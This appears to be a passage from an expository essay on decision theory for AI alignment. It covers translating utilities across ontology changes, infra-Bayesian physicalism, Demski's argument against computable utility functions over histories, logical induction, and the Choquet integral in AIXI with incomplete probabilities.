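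A person can be coherent in every context and still have no single utility function that covers all of them. Suppose that when she thinks about outcomes A, B, C and D, the step from A to B matters as much to her as the step from C to D. When she thinks about C, D, E and F, the step from C to D matters as much as the step from E to F. But when she thinks about E, F, A and B, the step from E to F matters twice as much as the step from A to B. We can choose scales on which any two of these contexts agree, but not all three. Dietrich's axioms allow this, and he concludes that utilities do need revising.

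### Keeping the old concepts

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, thinks that an agent can learn new physics without translating its utility function. Demski had argued that utility should not be a function of a complete physical description of the world. Kosoy agrees that an agent should not need to know microscopic physics at the start, but she would define utility over the world as described in a high-level ontology. The agent would then treat physics as a more detailed theory of how the things in that ontology behave. The agent that cares about temperature would still care about it, and would use quantum theory to predict what a heater does. Similarly, someone who cares about people has a rough model of what a person is, and anything that fits the model counts as a person, whatever it turns out to be made of.

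Demski doubts that human values belong to any one ontology. An economist may describe social life in terms of individuals and their utilities, and a hippie in terms of good and bad energy. Someone who finds merit in both descriptions has to work out how to combine their values, and Demski sees no reason to assume that this process ever ends. Kosoy replies that human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and that an AI system would have to learn how they change because no mathematical principle of rationality determines it.

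Under Kosoy's proposal, the utility function always applies, but it may no longer give the right answer. If the cinema-goer kept "a French film" as the thing she valued and used her new idea only to predict what she would see, she would give a utility of 6 to two hours of dialogue she could not follow. The proposal works best for concepts whose value does not depend on details the agent discovers later.

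### Valuing computations

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel look for an ontology of value that every physical theory can share. One option is to give each theory a map from its own states to the things the agent values, much like de Blanc's φ. They reject this because an agent that favours simple hypotheses would then have to take seriously hypotheses in which the laws of physics depend on the things it values. For example, once a hypothesis includes a definition of paperclips, it takes little extra code to add that a fundamental constant of physics doubles if all the paperclips are red.

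They attach value to computations instead. An agent's loss, the opposite of utility, depends on which computations the universe runs and on their results. For an agent that wants diamonds, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics that defines a diamond. A new physical theory can change the agent's beliefs about which computations are running, but the computations are the same under every theory.

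*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* uses 7 × 9 as an example to explain what it means for the universe to run a computation. The universe has run this computation if its physical history is compatible only with the answer 63, perhaps because someone used a calculator. If the same history is also compatible with 42, nothing in the world depends on the answer, and the universe has not run the computation. An agent must be able to be uncertain about arithmetic to use this test. A standard Bayesian agent can't be, so it would conclude that every computation is always running. Kosoy and Appel's agent is infra-Bayesian, meaning that it has a set of probability distributions instead of one. It chooses the policy with the lowest expected loss under whichever distribution is worst for that policy.

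The original theory requires monotonicity, which means running more computations can never make things worse. Kosoy gives the example of an agent with only two possible experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. It must rank having both at least as high as having only one, and having one at least as high as having neither. It cannot prefer not to exist, however unpleasant it finds red rooms. In general, no outcome can be worse than the destruction of the universe, and adding a separate world can never be bad, even if everyone in it is miserable.

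The restriction follows from the fact that the agent can establish that the universe runs a certain computation but can never rule one out, because a closer look at the physics might reveal it. An agent that prepares for the worst would have to assume that any computation it wanted to avoid was already running, so wanting to avoid it could not affect the agent's choices. Kosoy calls the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution Kosoy knows of involves accepting something philosophically strange.

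*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* removes the restriction by changing how the agent infers computations from physics. The agent now concentrates on the possibilities in which the universe runs as few computations as its hypothesis allows, so it can gain by preventing one. Kosoy and Appel had pointed out a difficulty with ruling out computations this way. Learning more about the universe's small-scale structure should narrow an agent's uncertainty, but it might instead reveal a computation the agent had excluded.

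With or without the restriction, someone has to translate diamonds, or friendship, into computations before the agent starts. Kosoy and Appel work out an example for the Game of Life, a simple simulated world in which cells on a grid switch on and off. The choice of ontology also settles some questions of value in advance. Because it does not matter where a computation runs, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a diamond would seem to count as much as a real one, which someone who values diamonds might not accept.

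### Whether one translation is correct

An agent's old values rule out some translations. If the robot wanted to be at the right end of the corridor, sending it to the left end would be a mistake on any view. Dietrich's rules also forbid the cinema-goer from reversing her preference between a German film and an evening at home just because she now draws a new distinction among French films.

Whether anything further narrows the choice of translation depends partly on what a utility is. Copying the 6 to a film the cinema-goer cannot follow would be right if she liked French films for the sound of the language, but would misrepresent what she wanted if she liked them for their plots. Her earlier choices fit both explanations, because she had never compared a film that was easy to follow with one that was hard to follow. For a realist, her reasons can make one translation correct even though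 no choice revealed them. A constructivist has only her preferences to go by, and she had none between the two kinds of film, so any values she now adopts are new.

Realists cannot always find a correct translation either. The robot's designers may have picked the second square without thinking about its distance from either end, and people may value diamonds or friendship without having a view about simulated ones. The old values then rule out some translations, and someone has to choose among the rest. Coherence does not settle that choice, just as it does not settle the weights Aneri gives her different selves.

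## When a whole history cannot be scored

Several of the theories above assign utilities to complete histories. If a history never ends, no agent can read all of it, and its value may depend on the part the agent has not read. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) uses this problem to argue against reductive utility, a view that Demski suspects many people hold without stating it.

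The view combines three claims. First, an agent's beliefs are about possible worlds, each of which is a complete physical configuration of the universe. Second, utility is a function of these worlds. Third, a program can compute that function. The second claim implies that someone who knew every physical fact could not be unsure how good the world was. If the universe consists of quarks and an agent values beauty, its utility function has to identify what is beautiful from the quarks. Demski thinks the third claim excludes more than it appears to. It may look harmless because an agent would seem unable to use a utility function it can't evaluate.

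### Why a computable utility function is continuous

Suppose a history is an infinite string of symbols, one for each day. A program cannot read the whole string, so to compute the utility it has to accept any margin of error ε, print a number within ε of the right answer, and stop. By then it has read only finitely many symbols. It would print the same number for every other history that begins with those symbols, so the utilities of all these histories lie within 2ε of one another. A computable utility function is therefore continuous, which means that histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility.

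Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, state the condition exactly. A function f on histories is uniformly continuous if for every ε there is a number of steps H such that

|f(w) − f(w′)| ≤ ε whenever w and w′ have the same first H symbols.

Discounted rewards meet this condition. If each day's reward is between 0 and 1 and counts 0.9 times as much as the reward of the day before, all the rewards after the first 66 days together add less than 0.01 to the total.

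Continuity also makes a goal learnable. Yang and colleagues prove that for any uniformly continuous goal, an agent in an unknown environment can probably find a nearly optimal policy after a number of trials fixed in advance. They had shown earlier that this fails for goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "this eventually happens". Suppose an agent must pick one of two rooms and stay there for ever. In one room, a door to the goal has a one-in-a-million chance of opening each day, and in the other it never opens. If all that matters is reaching the goal eventually, the agent is certain to succeed in the first room and cannot succeed in the second, but it will probably see no difference after a thousand days in each. An even smaller chance would require a longer trial, so no fixed number of days is always enough. An agent that discounts the future loses little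 by confusing the two rooms. Some discontinuous goals are learnable too.

### A button with no deadline

In Demski's example of a discontinuous preference, an agent gets 10 for pressing a button, whichever day it does so, and −10 if it never does. We can write its history as a string of 0s with a 1 on the day of any press. A program can search the string and print 10 when it finds a 1. If there is no 1, it searches for ever, because the press could still come on a later day. A history without a press and one with a press after a million days agree on their first million symbols, but their utilities differ by 20. The function is not continuous, so no program can compute it.

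The example comes from a puzzle called the procrastination paradox. On any given day the agent loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow to press the button, but if it reasons this way every day, it never presses the button and ends up with −10.

We could try to make the function computable by starting each string with an extra symbol that records whether the agent ever presses the button. A program would then need to read only that symbol. But some strings would no longer describe a possible history, such as one that starts by recording a press and then contains only 0s. The agent also lives through the history day by day, so it never sees the extra symbol.

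A defender of reductive utility may be glad to exclude such preferences, because that gets rid of the paradox, but some ordinary wishes have the same form. For example, someone may want a language never to die out but, if it does, not mind whether its last speaker dies in a hundred years or a million. We could replace the agent's preference with a computable one by making a first press on day n worth 20 × 0.99ⁿ − 10, which starts near 10, falls to about 0 by day 69 and then approaches −10. A discount factor nearer to 1 would fit the original preference better over any given number of days, but it would still describe an agent that minds delay, unlike the original one.

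### Updating without the whole history

An agent can act on this preference without evaluating any complete history. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.2 to never pressing the button and 0.8/2ⁿ to pressing it for the first time on day n. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. After k days without a press, its probability of ever pressing the button is

(0.8/2ᵏ) / (0.2 + 0.8/2ᵏ),

and its expected utility falls accordingly.

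| Days without a press | Probability of a later press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −3.3 |
| 10 | 0.004 | −9.9 |

Each row takes only a little arithmetic, although no program can compute the utility function behind it. Pressing the button today is worth 10, which is more than the agent's prospects are worth in any row, so the agent knows it should press at once.

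In these calculations the agent uses values for only two propositions, "I will press the button some day" and "I never will". Jeffrey's theory already allows this, because it assigns values directly to propositions. Demski concludes that the agent does not need a utility function over worlds, and finds it easier to believe that people have expectations about propositions than that they have utility functions. Demski later acknowledged that the essay set up a false dichotomy for illustration. Someone could, for example, keep utility as a function of worlds and give up only the claim that a program can compute it.

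### Prices in place of a utility function

The probabilities in the table were assumed. But if the agent is a program, whether it will ever press the button can be a mathematical question. Demski therefore prefers logical induction, a theory that allows uncertainty about mathematics.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day while a slower process proves theorems. The probabilities act as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner that gives the sentence a probability of 0.5 must buy or sell shares at 50 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If a price kept swinging between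 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually settle. In the limit they are also coherent, so provable sentences, for example, have a probability of 1 and refutable ones have a probability of 0.

Logical inductors also have expectations about numbers they cannot yet calculate. Let X be 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if it does not. Its utility is 20X − 10, so it values its prospects at

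20 × (price of "I will press the button some day") − 10.

This calculation does not take a history as input. The agent may revise its expectations in any way that an efficient trader can't exploit, including after further thought without new observations. Demski suggests that shares in utility could pay out gradually as rewards arrive. If they never paid out, they would be priced like collector's items, but trading would still push the agent's valuations towards consistency with one another.

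These guarantees hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that we could set all of a logical inductor's probabilities to 0 on day 23 and it would still satisfy the definition. The algorithm is also very inefficient, and it does not make decisions.

Even in the long run, a logical inductor can be wrong about whether something will ever happen. Suppose the agent can press the button now for 10, or wait until a certain program finishes and then press it for 20. If it never presses, it still gets −10. The program will run for ever, but the agent's axioms are too weak to prove this. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the agent will learn not to expect the program to finish by any computable deadline, even one that moves further away each day. But its probability that the program will finish eventually cannot approach zero. That probability is the price of a share that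 pays a dollar if the program finishes. If the price fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share for 50 cents, another for 25 cents, and so on, never spending more than a dollar in total. Since the axioms cannot rule out that the program finishes, the shares might still pay a dollar each.

Suppose the probability settles at 0.8. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−10) = 14, and pressing now is worth 10, so the agent waits every day and never presses the button, though it still expects to press it eventually. In the earlier table, the agent divided its 0.8 among particular days, so each day without a press removed some of that probability. A logical inductor can keep expecting a press without assigning the probability to particular days. This is logically consistent because the usual axioms of arithmetic allow "nonstandard" numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number, and the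 program might finish after a nonstandard number of steps.

Demski accepts that coherent agents can make this mistake, because their ability to examine their own decision-making is limited. But people who built such an agent might strongly object to what it did. Demski regards this as a possible alignment problem and asks what feedback could prevent it.

### Whether anyone needs uncomputable utilities

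In a review of Demski's essay, Kosoy doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions. She is wary of generalising for its own sake and points out that researchers do not yet fully understand rational agents with computable ones.

She also objects that an agent with a discontinuous utility function may have no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which first pressing a button on day t is worth 1 − 1/t and never pressing it is worth 0. Pressing on day 2 is worth 0.5 and pressing on day 10 is worth 0.9. Whichever day the agent chooses, the next day would have been better. Demski's own button example does not have this problem, because pressing on any day is optimal. Demski wants a theory that covers every coherent preference, so that it excludes none that people actually have. Where no best policy exists, Demski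 hopes to limit the agent's losses, but has not shown that this is possible.

Kosoy's most specific objection is that expectations can be as hard to compute as utilities. Suppose someone writes a random program by tossing a coin for each bit, and the agent presses the button on day n if and only if the program finishes after n steps. Simulating any number of days is easy, because we only have to run the program for that many steps. But the probability that the agent ever presses the button is the probability that a random program finishes, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. We can find better and better lower bounds by running more programs for longer, but we never learn how far they are from the true value. The expected utilities in the table were easy to calculate only because we specified the total probability of a press.

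A logical inductor's estimates of such a number would converge, but not necessarily to the right answer. Kosoy thinks that a complete theory would also have to specify the language of the agent's propositions, explain how the propositions' values change with observations, and prove that agents who follow the theory do well. Her objections don't settle whether the preference about the button is coherent, but they do show that an agent can give up its utility function over histories and still be unable to calculate what its options are worth.

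### Histories that break off

An agent can also have the opposite problem, where its predictions stop too soon. AIXI weighs every program that could be producing its observations, including programs that print some symbols and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify and remove all of these programs, so AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1.

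Wyeth and Hutter ask how an agent with a utility function over histories should treat the missing probability. It can be read as the chance that the history ends there, which researchers often describe as the agent's death, or as the agent's ignorance about what happens next. Suppose a plan has a 0.5 chance of leading to a history worth 10 and a 0.3 chance of leading to one worth 4, with 0.2 missing. No possible continuation is worth less than 4. The plan's value depends on how we interpret the missing 0.2.

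| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Calculation | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The history ends, which is worth 0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 | 6.2 |
| The agent assumes the worst continuation | 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 | 7 |
| The agent ignores the gap and rescales the rest | (0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4) / 0.8 | 7.75 |

If another plan were certain to be worth 6.5, the agent should choose it under the first treatment but not under the other two.

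The second treatment is an example of the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities do not add up. If ν is the agent's incomplete probability function and utilities are never negative, the Choquet integral of a utility function u is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db,

with b running from 0 upwards. For each level b, we take the probability that utility is at least b, and then we add up the results. In the example, every continuation is worth at least 4, so the levels from 0 to 4 have probability 1 and contribute 4. Only the better history reaches the levels from 4 to 10, which have probability 0.5 and contribute 3. The total is 7. We get the same answer by considering every way of distributing the missing 0.2, which gives expected utilities from 7 to 8.2, and taking the lowest. When nothing is missing, the Choquet integral is the ordinary expected utility.

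Wyeth and Hutter also show how to turn this rule back into ordinary expected utility. They enlarge the list of outcomes to include every finite history, so "the history stops here" becomes an outcome. That outcome gets the missing 0.2, so the probabilities again add up to 1. They prove there is exactly one way to do this. If each unfinished history has the utility of its worst continuation, expected utility over the longer list equals the Choquet integral, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory applies again. The longer list also allows other values for unfinished histories, such as the 0 in the table. The Choquet integral cannot reproduce that value because it is lower than the value of any continuation.

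This resembles the redescriptions that reconcile Allais's choices with the axioms, since it adds outcomes until the standard formula works. If histories really can end, the new outcomes are events that might happen. But they may instead represent gaps in the agent's predictions, in which case the agent need not believe that history might stop.

Assuming the worst can make an agent less cautious. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can take a safe reward of 1 each day or try for a reward of 2. Each time it tries for 2, the interaction has an even chance of ending before the reward arrives. The reward on day t has a weight of 1/2ᵗ. Always playing safe is worth 1. If an ending means no more rewards, always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent should play safe. The Choquet integral values an unfinished history as if its worst possible continuation followed. The only possible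 rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation is a reward of 1 every day. This raises the value of always taking the risk from 2/3 to 4/3, so the agent should take it.

If we add 0 to the list of possible rewards, the worst continuation has no further rewards. Taking the risk is then worth 2/3 again, even if the agent is certain it will never receive a reward of 0 while the interaction continues. Adding an outcome with probability zero makes no difference in ordinary expected utility theory, but here it reverses the decision, so the agent's choice depends on which rewards we list as possible.

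If the missing probability is treated as a chance of death, after which there are no more rewards, an agent whose rewards are all negative does best by ending the interaction as soon as it can. The Choquet integral gives it no such incentive, because an unfinished history is never worth more than its worst continuation. If a program can approximate the agent's probabilities and its continuous utility function from below, another program can also approximate the Choquet value from below. This is not always possible for the value calculated by treating the missing probability as a chance of death.

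In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a short summary of the work, Wyeth says nobody has sufficiently justified reading the missing probability as a chance of death. But Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. They also require utility functions to be continuous, to ensure a best policy exists, so their theory does not cover Demski's button.
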